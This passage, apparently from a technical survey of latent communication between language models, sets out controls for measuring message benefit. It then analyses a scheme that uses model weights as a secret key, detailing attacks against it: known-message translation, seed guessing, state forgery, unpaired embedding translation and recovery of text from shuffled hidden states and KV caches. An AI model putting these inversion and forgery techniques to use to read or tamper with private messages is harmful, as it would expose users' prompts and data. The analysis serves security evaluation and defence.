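| QASC | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | +34.0 |

Replacing a fact in the sender's input gave more specific evidence. The receiver switched to the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9% of cases in the first task and in every case in the second. As in Marincat's packet swaps, the answer depended on the content of the message.

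By the decomposition above, only 8.2 of the 34.0 points on QASC are system gain, and the other 25.8 are harm from wrong messages. Training also encouraged the adapter to preserve the correct answer's label in each message, so the vectors may mostly have conveyed which of the eight options the sender chose.

The timing of the exchange made a large difference. On QASC, a single exchange just before the final decision scored 87.8%, higher than the matched score in the table, which came from four earlier exchanges. On the code task, a late exchange scored only 10.8%, where the second model needs information about which code to find before it can reply.

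These results do not show that diffusion models are inherently better at using messages, because the messages were useful for the tasks and the training directly supervised their content. Left-to-right models can also respond to such training. When Du and colleagues removed the part of Interlat's training that rewards different responses to matched and mismatched messages, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 58.8%, below the 62.1% achieved without messages. Gazzaev and colleagues did not compare their channel with a matched text channel, and reusing an adapter on a different task without retraining brought no detectable benefit.

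### A checklist of controls

At least one test should give the sender information that the receiver needs and cannot work out. Tests also need enough questions for a precise estimate. If a fraction $c$ of answers change between right and wrong when the message changes, a 95% confidence interval for a small pairing gain extends about $1.96\sqrt{c/n}$ either side of the estimate for $n$ questions. When $c = 0.1$, that is 2.8 percentage points for 500 questions and 8 for 60. To show that the effect is negligible, the whole interval has to lie within a margin chosen in advance, so it is not enough for the interval to include zero.

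The controls below keep the models, prompts and decoding settings fixed, except where the control itself changes them.

1. *No message.* If the receiver does as well alone, the channel adds nothing on this task. The receiver may be unable to read the message or may not need it.
2. *A zeroed message of the same shape.* If zeros work as well as the real message, the improvement comes from the adapter or from having extra positions to attend to. If they do much worse than no message, they are disrupting the receiver, and beating them proves little.
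3. *Noise with the same average and spread as real messages.* If noise works as well, the receiver is responding to general properties of the messages. On unfamiliar household tasks, Du and colleagues' 7B receiver scored 64.9% with such noise and 65.4% with real messages. Noise with an average of zero gave 61.9%, so most of the benefit there may have come from the average state. A collapse under noise shows only that the receiver is sensitive to what arrives.
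4. *A deranged message.* If accuracy stays the same, the gain doesn't depend on the message's content. If accuracy falls well below that of the receiver alone, the pairing gain mostly measures harm, and the system gain is the better guide to usefulness.
5. *The same content as text.* If text helps and the latent message doesn't, the channel is losing the content. If neither helps, the task is probably unsuitable or the receiver too weak. If text does as well, the latent form has to justify itself by speed or cost. Both versions need comparable training.
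6. *A stronger sender.* If the sender improves greatly and the system doesn't, little of the sender's ability is getting through, provided that the task leaves the receiver room to improve. If the system does improve, it is worth checking whether a separate sender is necessary. Zhang and Emu do this by letting the receiver write its own message with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, they found no clear difference between that message and the sender's.

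## Using a model's weights as the key to its messages

If other models cannot decode a sender's raw states, a system might use that failure to keep its messages private. Okatan and colleagues build such a scheme, *Model-Bound Latent Exchange*, in which the trained weights serve as the secret key. They suggest it for aviation and other safety-critical systems, as a lightweight way to control who can read a message and to authenticate the model that sent it.

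### The proposal

The sender has the encoder of a trained model, and the intended receiver has the decoder of the same model. The sender transmits the encoder's state $H$ for a message $M$ in the open, and outsiders may know everything about the model except its weights. This follows an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

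The scheme relies on a property that Okatan and colleagues call *zero-shot decoder non-transferability*. It concerns a family of models that share the public recipe and differ only in their seeds. If model $j$ has encoder $E_j$ and decoder $D_j$, and $H=E_j(M)$, the property is

$$\Pr\big[D_{k}(H)=M\big]\;\begin{cases}\approx\text{chance} & \text{if } k\neq j,\\ \gg\text{chance} & \text{if } k=j.\end{cases}$$

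The decoder-binding advantage, about 97 percentage points for the three small transformers, measures how strongly the property holds.

Okatan and colleagues assume an attacker who sees every state and can train models with the public recipe. This attacker may try a mismatched decoder, fit an adapter or a substitute decoder to a limited number of known messages, or forge a state. The stated security goal is narrower, requiring only that the attacker stay near chance in the zero-shot setting. They argue that an attacker cannot collect messages together with their states, because the encoder runs privately, but they make an exception for messages that follow patterns.

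The encoder and decoder both have to stay secret. Anyone with the encoder can produce as many pairs of messages and states as they like and train a decoder on them, so a sender cannot publish its encoder as it could a public encryption key. An unmodified, openly available model such as Qwen3-4B offers no secrecy. Private fine-tuning may not add much, since DroidSpeak relies on variants of one base model computing similar caches.

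Okatan and colleagues recommend six measures for anyone who deploys the scheme:

1. Attach a signature or message authentication code to the message.
2. Quantise the state, which means storing it with fewer digits, or add noise to it.
3. Retrain the model or tune some of its layers from time to time, so that the key changes.
4. Keep the weights on trusted machines.
5. Limit the number of queries.
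6. Log the exchanges and look for anomalies.

They also warn that the scheme's security does not rest on any known hard problem. Some encryption methods come with a proof that breaking them would also solve a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, has no such proof, but cryptographers have attacked it in public for more than 25 years without publishing a practical break. Model-Bound Latent Exchange has neither such a proof nor a comparable record of withstanding public attacks.

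### An attacker who does not adapt

The definition above covers only decoders from one family, unchanged after training. It therefore covers only an attacker who tries a mismatched decoder and then gives up, which is about the weakest attacker possible. Definitions of secure encryption cover every attacker with realistic computing power, including those who use methods the designer never considered.

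A key-exchange scheme based on neural networks has failed this stricter test before. *Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks* (Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter, 2001) proposed a way for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Each party has a small network with three hidden units, whose weights are secret whole numbers between, for example, −3 and 3. In every round, both networks receive the same public random input and each party announces a single output bit. When the bits differ, both parties adjust their weights by a fixed rule. After about 400 rounds, the two sets of weights are exact opposites, and the parties can derive a key from them.

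To test the scheme, the three physicists simulated an eavesdropper with an identical network and the same learning rule. With 101 inputs per hidden unit, the eavesdropper took about 125 times as long as the two parties to reach the same weights. The physicists concluded that an opponent had "no chance" of decrypting the messages, though they had found no mathematical proof of this.

Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir's *Analysis of Neural Cryptography* explains why that eavesdropper fails and breaks the scheme in three ways. The two parties respond to each other's outputs, while an eavesdropper can only watch, so a plain imitation tends to drift away from them. The first attack keeps up to 2,500 imitations, splits each into variants that cover the possible states of the hidden units, and deletes those that predict the wrong output. In more than half the tests, an imitation found the key before the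 two parties had fully synchronised. The second attack corrects a wrong output by flipping the hidden unit closest to its threshold. With 100 random starts, it found the key before one of the parties did more than 90% of the time. The third attack tracks the probability of every possible value of every weight.

Klimov and colleagues wrote that the failure of a look-alike network was necessary for security "but far from being sufficient". The same criticism applies to zero-shot cross-decoding. The parties in Kanter and colleagues' scheme have a harder task, however, because they start without a shared secret.

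Researchers defended neural key exchange by allowing a wider range of weights. *Genetic attack on neural cryptography* (2005) reports that this makes the threshold-flipping attack exponentially less successful while synchronisation slows only polynomially. That result does not establish that the scheme resists other attacks. *Security of neural cryptography* (Mislovaty, Klein and colleagues, 2004) had already reported that a large group of cooperating attackers could recover the key.

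Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, used a more demanding test. They trained one network to encrypt 16-bit messages and another to decrypt them, giving both a fresh random key for each message. They also trained a third network, Eve, to read the messages without the key. They rewarded the first two networks for communicating accurately and for keeping Eve's guesses no better than chance. After training each pair, they froze it and trained five new Eves from scratch against it.

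The new Eves read the messages better than the old ones. Fourteen of 20 pairs passed the first stage, which required the original Eve to get at least 7.3 of 16 bits wrong, where guessing gets 8 wrong. The best new Eve for each of these pairs got 6.1 bits wrong on average, and as few as 4.67 for one pair. Ten pairs met the final standard of at least 6 wrong bits, though Eve still did better than guessing. In a public-key version, new Eves usually read the messages almost as well as the intended receiver.

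Abadi and Andersen say their method gives much weaker guarantees than classical cryptography and aims at secrecy without integrity. Even so, their networks faced an opponent that could learn, and used a new key for each message. Model-Bound Latent Exchange uses the same weights to encode every message until somebody retrains the model, and no experiment has yet trained an opponent against it.

### What a few known messages would reveal

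An attacker who learns what some of the messages say can fit a map from the sender's states to those of their own model. They train that model with the public recipe, using any seed, and run the known messages through its encoder. They then pair the resulting states with the intercepted states for the same messages and fit the map to these pairs. After that, they apply the map to everything the sender transmits and decode the result with their own decoder.

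Suppose that an exact linear map connects the two models' states. Each state vector has 256 numbers, so the fit needs 256 independent pairs of vectors, or 257 if the map includes an offset. The test strings have 8 to 30 characters, 19 on average, and the model adds a marker at each end, so a typical string supplies 21 vectors. Thirteen known strings supply

$$13\times 21=273$$

vectors, which is enough. Twelve would supply 252, just short.

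The figure of 13 strings comes from a calculation, not an actual attack, and it assumes that the states are linearly related, which Okatan and colleagues did not test. Several findings make an approximate linear map plausible. Maiorca and colleagues translated well between two autoencoders trained from different seeds using an affine map, although they used 1,000 pairs. Marincat's rotations failed on values missing from the fit but worked almost perfectly on values included in it. The messages here use only 83 different characters, so an attacker with a few dozen known strings will have seen nearly all of them. However, a character's state also depends on its position and neighbours, and the vectors from one string may be too alike to count as independent. I expect the attack to need more than 13 strings but not thousands. Testing this would take little compute, as the models train in fewer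 than 400 updates.

Even without a linear relation, an attacker could train a copy of the encoder itself. The closest precedent is *NeuraCrypt*, a scheme for sharing medical images. Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) proposed that a hospital pass its X-rays through a private neural network with random weights and publish the outputs with their diagnoses, so that others could train diagnostic models on the encoded images without seeing the originals. In an appendix, they trained a copy of the private network on known pairs of originals and encodings. The copy's error was a quarter of the baseline's, and they concluded that the scheme "cannot defend against plaintext attacks".

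Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) went further in *NeuraCrypt is not private*. They had the original images and the encodings, but did not know which image went with which encoding. They started with a classifier that distinguished matching pairs of image patches from mismatched ones with up to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They then improved the matching in stages until they could train a copy of the private network. The attack matched all 14,643 X-rays in the designers' public challenge to their encodings in under six hours on one machine.

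Recovering a key of millions of weights need not take millions of messages, because each message gives the attacker many numbers to fit. The private network had about 30 million weights, but Carlini and colleagues point out that each image and its encoding provide about half a million numbers, so 60 pairs contain enough to determine every weight. The same calculation can be done for the small transformers. I estimate from the published dimensions that the encoder has about 3.2 million weights. A typical string provides 21 × 256, or 5,376, numbers, so about 590 known strings would match the number of weights. Having that many numbers does not guarantee that training would find the solution.

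NeuraCrypt's designers replied that someone who already has all the originals has no reason to attack. They said a realistic attacker would have only the encodings and some similar public images, and that nobody had broken the scheme under those conditions. Carlini and colleagues agreed that their attack needed known images, but said a patient could easily get one by having a scan. They added that a published dataset has to stay private almost indefinitely, and that attacks will keep improving during that time.

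The designers' reply would be weaker still for a live channel. A hospital publishes its dataset once, but a channel keeps carrying new messages, so an eavesdropper can wait for ones with predictable contents. Aircraft, for example, send many reports in fixed formats, often about things outsiders can observe, such as the aircraft's position. An attacker may also be able to cause an event and record the message that follows.

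### The same message gives the same state

An eavesdropper can learn something about the messages without fitting a model. After training, the encoder is deterministic, so the same message always produces the same state, apart from any rounding differences. If an aircraft sends "engine normal" every minute, the eavesdropper can see when the message changes. Once they find out what a state means, they will recognise it whenever it recurs.

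*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) set the standard that rules this out. An attacker who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the encrypted message should learn nothing about its contents. Cryptographers usually express this as a game. The attacker may ask for encryptions of any messages they like, then submits two messages of the same length. The defender encrypts one of the two, chosen at random, and the attacker guesses which. The encryption is secure if no practical attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

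The attacker can always win against a deterministic encoder by asking for the state of the first message and checking whether it matches the one the defender returned. The blog post *Why IND-CPA implies randomized encryption* explains that a system with a shared secret key must therefore also produce different encryptions of the same message.

The noise in the second hardening measure could supply the missing randomness only if it were strong enough to stop the legitimate receiver from reading the message too. Suppose the sender adds independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to every coordinate. The attacker can request each of the two messages many times and average the results to find its clean state. The attacker can then choose whichever clean state is nearer to the one received, and no decoder, including the legitimate one, can tell the two messages apart more reliably.

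Noise makes a translation only slightly harder to fit. By the regression formula for noisy pairs, 61 known strings would bring the squared error of a least-squares map to within 25% of the lowest that any linear map can reach, and 122 strings would bring it to within about 11%. If the sender rounds the states without adding anything random, equal messages still have equal states.

### How large is the secret?

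Each of the small transformers has about 7.4 million weights, by my estimate, or some 240 million bits at full precision. But the public recipe and the seed together determine all of them. When Okatan and colleagues retrained a model from its original seed, they got exactly the same weights. An attacker who can reproduce the training setup therefore only has to guess the seed, and can check each guess without knowing any message:

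1. Train a model from the candidate seed.
2. Decode an intercepted state with it.
3. Run the decoded text back through the same model's encoder and compare the result with the intercepted state.

With the right seed, the two states match whenever the decoder has recovered the text correctly. Model M1 does this for about eleven strings in twelve. The experiment used the seeds 111, 222 and 333. Trying every seed below 1,000 would take fewer than 400,000 weight updates in total, which one graphics card could probably do in hours.

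Research code commonly uses small seeds so that others can repeat the experiment. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021), which locks an image classifier with secret keys, generated those keys in its experiments from the seed 42 and, for one method, used the password "password". This is harmless in a published experiment, but a builder who copied the code into a product would also copy the key.

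A large random seed largely solves the problem, because a full 64-bit seed has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible values, too many to try even with models this small. Modern ciphers, though, usually have keys of at least 128 bits. Training a large model is so expensive that an attacker could afford few guesses, and an attacker with the right seed might still get different weights on different hardware. The builder could also draw the starting weights from a cryptographic random source and keep no seed. Any of these would make the key hard to guess, but an attacker with known messages doesn't need to guess it.

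Other schemes use an explicit key. In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026), the owner generates a secret master key and derives numbers from it with HMAC-SHA256, a standard cryptographic function. The distributed model has scrambled layers that cannot be corrected without those numbers. The master key has a known size and comes from a process designed to produce secrets, whereas the size of the secret in trained weights depends on how someone started the training.

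### Who sent the state?

Okatan and colleagues ask whether a decoder's output alone can authenticate the model that encoded the message. Their experiment provides limited evidence that it can. When another model's encoder produces the state, the decoder outputs gibberish, so an outsider who simply uses their own encoder cannot choose what text the receiver reads.

However, the receiver must be able to tell when a message has been decoded wrongly. The messages in the experiment were random strings, so a wrongly decoded string looks much like a genuine one. In a real system, the receiver would need to know what a valid message looks like, and even then it could miss some errors, because a corrupted flight level could still be a valid flight level.

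An attacker with enough known messages can forge states as well as read them, by fitting the translation in the opposite direction. They encode a false message with their own model, translate the state into the sender's coordinates and transmit it. Even before fitting a translation, they can replay an old state. They might also splice two recorded states together, since each character has its own vector, though nobody has reported whether the decoder would accept the result.

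The receiver can forge messages too. Anyone who has the decoder's weights can start with an arbitrary state and adjust it by gradient descent until it decodes to the text they want. A readable message therefore cannot prove to a third party, such as an accident investigator, that the sender wrote it.

The first hardening measure addresses most of this, but it uses an ordinary signature or secret key rather than the weights. Okatan and colleagues attach the code to the text $M$, so the receiver has to decode the state before it can check the code. M1 gets 8.2% of strings wrong even without interference, and those genuine messages would fail the check.

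### Retraining as a change of key

Okatan and colleagues compare periodic retraining to *forward secrecy*, the property that stealing the current key doesn't expose earlier messages. For this, both ends would have to delete the old weights. Even then, an attacker who had recorded old states and knew enough old messages could fit a translation for that period.

Delivering the new key is a bigger problem. After one end retrains the model, the other needs its half of the weights, and a complete small transformer is about 30 MB at four bytes per weight. Sending the weights safely requires an already secure channel, which could have carried the messages themselves. Alternatively, both ends could retrain from a new secret seed. The seed is then the real key, and the two ends could use it, or a longer one, with a standard cipher for a tiny fraction of the computation.

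Tuning a few layers takes less compute, but it may not change the key enough. One of Marincat's pairs of groups could use each other's packets perfectly after training from the same starting weights on differently ordered data. If a tuned model stays as close to its earlier version as those groups were to each other, a translation an attacker fitted before the change may still work. Anyone who relies on tuning should test whether the old decoder and an old adapter still work on the new states.

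*Unextractable Protocol Models*, by Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, describes a method that deliberately makes parts of a model incompatible. Many participants train and run one large network together, each holding only part of it, and the method is designed so that nobody can assemble a complete copy from the parts. It is meant to protect the weights and does not use them to protect messages.

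Query limits work against an attacker who can choose what the encoder processes, but not against a passive eavesdropper, who makes no queries and leaves no trace in the logs. If a few dozen known messages are enough for an attack, any limit that allows useful traffic is also likely to be too high to prevent it.

### Uses for weight binding

Accuracy drops so sharply between matched and mismatched models that a test message can catch mistakes. Suppose an update installs a new encoder on one machine and leaves the old decoder on another. If the two versions come from different seeds, one test message will reveal the fault, because the matching decoder gets nearly every character right and the wrong one gets about one in a hundred. A checksum of the weights is simpler and also catches differences too small to prevent decoding, but a test message checks the whole path, including whether the software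 takes the state from the right layer and handles padding correctly.

Differences between seeds can also help identify models, as SeedPrints does. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that biases from the starting weights last through training, so a fingerprint can distinguish models that differ only in their seeds. That could help an owner show where a copied model came from, and it doesn't require keeping messages secret.

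A related idea is to prepare data so that only one model can use it well. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) alters inputs in directions that barely affect the chosen model's first layer. The chosen model's predictions barely change, while those of other models get much worse. The paper proves bounds on both effects, which Okatan and colleagues do not. The bound for other models depends on how their weights differ from the chosen model's, so it doesn't guarantee that a model retrained on the altered inputs would still perform poorly.

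Using different seeds for the teacher and student is a less reliable barrier to subliminal learning. In a poster by Okatan, students whose seed differed from the teacher's still picked up the hidden trait about half as strongly as same-seed students, though Okatan describes different seeds as a source of resilience.

For messages, weight binding can at most add a small obstacle for someone who has the wrong model and does not try to adapt it. It also turns a 19-character string into a state of about 21 kilobytes at four bytes per number, more than a thousand times the size of the text. A builder who already needs to send states can add this obstacle without sending more data, but should assume that outsiders will be able to read those states.

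## Recovering messages without paired examples

The most direct attack on the proposal to use a model's weights as a key is to fit a translation to latent messages whose meaning is known. An interceptor who doesn't know what any of the messages mean can't do this, but can still exploit patterns in the latent states, especially if they have the sender's weights.

### Matching the shapes of two collections

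Many search systems store each document as a *text embedding*, a single vector for a whole passage, unlike the token embeddings at a language model's input. The encoders learn to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what a thief could learn from a stolen collection of text embeddings. The thief has none of the documents and can't run or identify the encoder. They know only that the documents are in English, and they can run a different encoder on their own texts.

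The thief can try to match the overall shapes of the two collections of states. For example, models A and B might have states that differ by a quarter turn and messages that fall into three groups. In A the groups centre on (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1), and in B on (0, 0), (0, 4) and (−1, 0). With unlabelled states from both models, the thief can compare the two triangles, even if no message appears in both collections. Both triangles have sides of 1, 4 and about 4.1, so only one pairing of the corners fits, which reveals the quarter turn. Six pairings would fit if all three sides were equal, and every rotation would fit if the states formed a round cloud with no groups.

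A network can learn to translate between two models' representations without paired examples only if both models arrange meanings in much the same way, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. Jha and colleagues conjecture that text encoders are similar enough for this to work.

### How vec2vec learns without pairs

Their method, vec2vec, connects two encoders through a shared space. Let $I_m$ be a small network that takes vectors from encoder $m$ into that space, $T$ a network that both encoders share, and $O_m$ a small network that takes vectors back out. The translation from encoder 1 to encoder 2 is

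$$F_{1\to2}=O_2\circ T\circ I_1 .$$

Training has no correct translations to copy, so it imposes four indirect requirements.

1. *Adversarial training.* Additional networks learn to tell translated vectors from the target encoder's real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. A similar contest in the shared space makes the two encoders' vectors indistinguishable there.
2. *Reconstruction.* A vector that goes into the shared space and back out to its own encoder should return unchanged.
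3. *Cycle consistency.* A vector translated to the other encoder and back should also return unchanged, so $F_{2\to1}(F_{1\to2}(u))\approx u$.
4. *Preserved geometry.* The dot product of two vectors should stay about the same after translation.

Adversarial training alone could produce realistic vectors for the wrong documents. A translator might swap the regions for sport and cookery, and cycle consistency would not detect this if the return translation swapped them back. Preserving the geometry helps because sport and cookery probably lie at different distances from other topics. For one pair of encoders, vec2vec matched 91% of texts correctly. This fell to zero when Jha and colleagues removed any one of the geometric requirement, cycle consistency or the adversarial training in the shared space.

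### How well the translations work

The researchers trained each translator on two sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. No passage was in both sets. To test a translator, they translated the vector for a new passage and found the closest of 8,192 vectors from the other encoder, only one of which represented the same passage.

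They compared vec2vec with two baselines, the raw vectors without translation and optimal transport. Optimal transport matched the two complete sets of test vectors to each other, which is an easier task because the correct matches are all present. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, later repeated the experiment with a simpler method. The table gives the share of passages for which the closest vector was the right one.

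| Encoders | Raw vectors | Optimal transport | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on different base models (14 directed pairs) | 0% | 0% | 82–100% | 96–100% |
| Built on the same base model, BERT (6 directed pairs) | 99–100% | 100% | 99–100% | 100% |

The encoders built on BERT needed no translation, probably because they started from the same pretrained weights. The evidence for vec2vec therefore comes from the other 14 pairs, where it succeeded and both baselines failed completely.

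A real thief would not have the list of candidates, so Jha and colleagues also tested what the translated vectors reveal about the documents. They compared each translated tweet with 19 topic names. The closest topic was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets, about the same as with vectors that needed no translation. They then used an existing method to turn the translated vectors of 50 company emails back into text. For the best pairs of encoders, a language model classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the email. For instance, an email to John listing trades became a sentence about future transactions awaiting "John G". The leak is serious because it reveals the subject and some names, though the exact wording is lost.

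The method did much worse on texts unlike its training data. On medical records, it found the right match only 1% to 60% of the time for encoders with different base models. It also did poorly with CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text, where accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. The method needs many vectors from the unknown encoder. In one test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors but 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

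### A linear version

Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces the adversarial training with a larger-scale version of the triangle comparison. It centres both collections, divides each into 20 clusters, and pairs the clusters so that the similarities between clusters in one collection match those in the other as closely as possible. After 30 such rounds, it uses the paired clusters as anchors for relative representations, which give a rough match between individual vectors. A Procrustes fit turns this match into a rotation. The method then repeatedly translates the vectors, finds their nearest neighbours in the other collection, and fits the rotation again. It averages successive rotations, so the final matrix is only approximately orthogonal.

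This took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics card for vec2vec, and about 26,000 vectors from each encoder were enough. For one pair of encoders, the method sometimes reached a worse solution, with around 90% accuracy. The results suggest that these encoders differ mostly by a rotation, and that the computation and data required would stop few attackers.

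The retrieval scores can make the translations look more precise than they are. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one was only 0.49 to 0.71. Dar points out that centring lowers this figure, because it removes a large component that all vectors from one encoder share. Even so, a translation can be good enough to pick one passage out of 8,192 and still contain errors that would matter to a decoder.

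### Why small autoencoders are a different case

Neither study tested a channel like the one Okatan and colleagues propose, which sends one state per character. The text encoders learned from large amounts of real language, whose meaning gives them a common structure. Okatan and colleagues' small transformers learned from random strings, which lack that meaning.

If every character in the strings is equally likely, swapping "a" and "k" throughout produces a collection of messages just as probable as the original. The states might fall into clear groups, one for each character, but their pattern would give an outsider almost no clue to which group stands for "a". At best, the outsider would recover each message with its characters replaced by unknown symbols.

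Real messages lack this protection because some letters and words are far more common than others, and many reports follow a fixed format. At about 21 vectors per message, 2,400 intercepted messages would also give an outsider about 50,000 vectors to work with. But the outsider has to get each character right, whereas an attack on text embeddings only has to reveal the topic. It is therefore unclear whether an attack without pairs would work on such a channel, and random strings are a poor way to test it.

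### When the outsider has the weights

An outsider who knows the sender's weights can run the encoder on a guessed text and compare the result with the intercepted states. A match can identify the text only if different texts produce different states. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, describe a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under certain conditions that GPT-2 meets, the map from a text to its last-layer states is *injective*, meaning no two texts give the same sequence of states.

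An outsider can recover a message one token at a time because each state in a language model depends only on the current token and earlier ones. They can find the first token by trying every vocabulary entry, then keep it fixed and look for the second. For a ten-token message and Qwen3-4B's vocabulary of 151,669 entries, this takes at most about 1.5 million trials, whereas guessing the whole message at once could take about $6\times10^{51}$. Injectivity alone does not make recovery easy. A cipher with a fixed key is also injective, since otherwise the receiver couldn't decrypt the message.

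In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues tested this search on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens and states from six layers. At every layer, the search recovered at least 99.7% of the prompts exactly. Trying the most likely tokens first reduced the average to about 100 trials per token, and a 50-token prompt typically took around two minutes. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the researchers accepted close matches. The search still succeeded, which shows that the states of different tokens are far enough apart to distinguish despite rounding, something the injectivity proof does not guarantee.

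Słowikowski and Majewski reported a different approach in July 2026. They start with an arbitrary vector at the model's input and adjust it by gradient descent until the model produces the intercepted state. They then test the real tokens closest to that vector. This method exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token passages of web text from GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when they doubled the number of adjustment steps and tested up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. The larger limit is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the stronger version relies partly on trial and error.

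The gradient method is slower and less accurate than SIPIT, the recovery program that accompanies the injectivity result. On the same 100 passages, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the gradient method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. Most of the errors involved common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close to many others. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover, and these are often the sensitive parts of a message. An attacker can also tell whether the recovery worked, because a wrong token leaves a clear mismatch with the intercepted states.

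Anyone who sends a complete set of states from a public model should therefore assume that an interceptor can read the text. A KV cache may be even easier to read. In many current models, the first layer's value vector for a token depends only on that token, so an outsider can identify the token by looking up the vector in a table. The search relies on every input being a token, so it doesn't directly cover the extra steps in LatentMAS, where an agent feeds its own states back as input. However, the cache that LatentMAS passes on also contains entries for the agent's written prompt.

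### Counting possible shuffles

Some systems rearrange a model's states in a secret way to try to hide them from an outsider who knows the model. They are usually meant for people who want a cloud company to run a language model without seeing their prompts. One of them, Centaur, shuffles the coordinates of the states and reorders the model's weights to match. Reordering both together doesn't change what the network computes, so the cloud company can do part of the computation on the shuffled states.

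Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *CENTAUR* that nobody could find the shuffle by trial and error. A state with 768 coordinates has 768! possible orders, or about $10^{1884}$. A key specifying one of these orders would be about 6,260 bits long, far longer than the key of a standard cipher such as AES.

Luo and colleagues also tested three existing methods of recovering text from states. On GPT-2 Large, the best method scored 0.91 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the original text that runs from 0 to 1, when the states were in their normal order. With shuffled states it scored 0.06, close to the 0.04 it got from random input. But these methods were not designed for shuffled states, so this is another test against attackers who do not adapt. The researchers also tried two ways of finding the shuffle itself, and neither worked. They acknowledge that their scheme has no theoretical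 guarantee of security.

An attacker doesn't need to find the shuffle, because shuffling changes only the order of the numbers in a state. Sorting (0.4, −1.2, 0.9) or any shuffled version of it gives (−1.2, 0.4, 0.9). Likewise, a state with 768 numbers gives the same sorted list under all 768! keys. Thomas and colleagues therefore run the model on each candidate token, sort the numbers in the resulting state, and compare them with the sorted numbers from the intercepted state.

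Thomas and colleagues tested a harder version in which each token's coordinates had their own shuffle and the tokens were also out of order. The token order can be recovered because each state depends on a different number of tokens, one for the first, two for the second, and so on. The attack recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts exactly, depending on the model and layer. They argued that it applies to three published schemes, including Centaur, but they ran it only on shuffled states, not on the complete systems.

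*PermLLM* (2024), which describes another of these schemes, had considered an attacker who tries different inputs until one gives the right set of numbers. It assumed this would take exponential computing power because it did not account for recovering the input one token at a time. It also notes that its shuffled values go to the user, who already knows the prompt. The attack therefore matters for PermLLM mainly if somebody else receives those values.

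### Why a statistical proof did not help

Luo and colleagues also support Centaur with a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other. The theorem shows that, on average over random linear maps, a mapped and shuffled vector depends on the original no more strongly than a single number computed from the original does. They took this as evidence that the shuffled state reveals very little.

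But even one number can identify a token if the outsider has a list of candidates. A 32-bit number can take more than four billion values, while a vocabulary has only tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Thomas and colleagues also constructed examples in which a pair of variables with a lower distance correlation is easier to reconstruct than a pair with a higher one. And the theorem covers only isolated vectors, not the links between tokens that make the step-by-step search possible.

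Combining noise with shuffling may work better. Thomas and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to Gemma's input embeddings, which barely changed its performance on a general benchmark. The attack's ROUGE-L score fell from 1.00 to 0.07 with shuffled states, but only to 0.93 with unshuffled ones. They warned that an improved attack might still succeed. The later conference version, *Hidden No More* (2025), describes their attack as effective against various noise-based defences. It proposes a different scheme, Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens among several parties.

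### Rotations and mixed caches

Sorting doesn't undo a rotation, but rotations also leave a trace. If the rows of $H$ are the states of a text and one secret rotation $Q$ acts on all of them, then

$$(HQ)(HQ)^\top=HH^\top .$$

Rotating the states by $Q$ preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so an outsider with the weights can check a guess at the text without knowing $Q$. The check works for any of the infinitely many possible rotations.

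*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes a scheme that uses a secret matrix to mix the states of different tokens. If the states followed a normal distribution, infinitely many combinations of states and matrices would produce the same mixture. Real states have more structure, so the paper also tests the scheme against a neural network trained to recover the original states.

In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues, in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke KV-Cloak, which combines a shuffle with two secret rotations to protect stored KV caches. For a block of value vectors $V$, with one row per token, it stores

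$$C=SP(VM+A).$$

$M$ rotates the coordinates, $A$ adds a secret marker to one row, $P$ shuffles the rows and $S$ mixes them. KV-Cloak uses a new $P$ for each block but reuses the same $S$, $M$ and $A$. A block of 16 tokens can be shuffled in 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways.

The attacker in this study knows none of the victim's messages but can submit their own prompts. If a prompt repeats one token, all the rows of $V$ in the first layer are the same, so shuffling them changes only the position of the marker. The marker has 16 possible positions, so the 21 trillion shuffles produce only 16 different results. By comparing these results, the attacker can learn enough about the fixed secrets to undo the protection on other people's caches.

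Yi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 real user prompts with 11 models. It recovered every token in each complete block, but not their order within it. They then used a language model to predict the order, and the resulting text had an average similarity of 0.95 to the original on a standard measure of sentence meaning. The attacker needs the model's weights, access to the protected caches, and prompts processed under the same secrets as the victim's. When the researchers changed those secrets, the old solution recovered only 0.4% of tokens, but repeating the attack recovered 100% again.

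### What the number of keys measures

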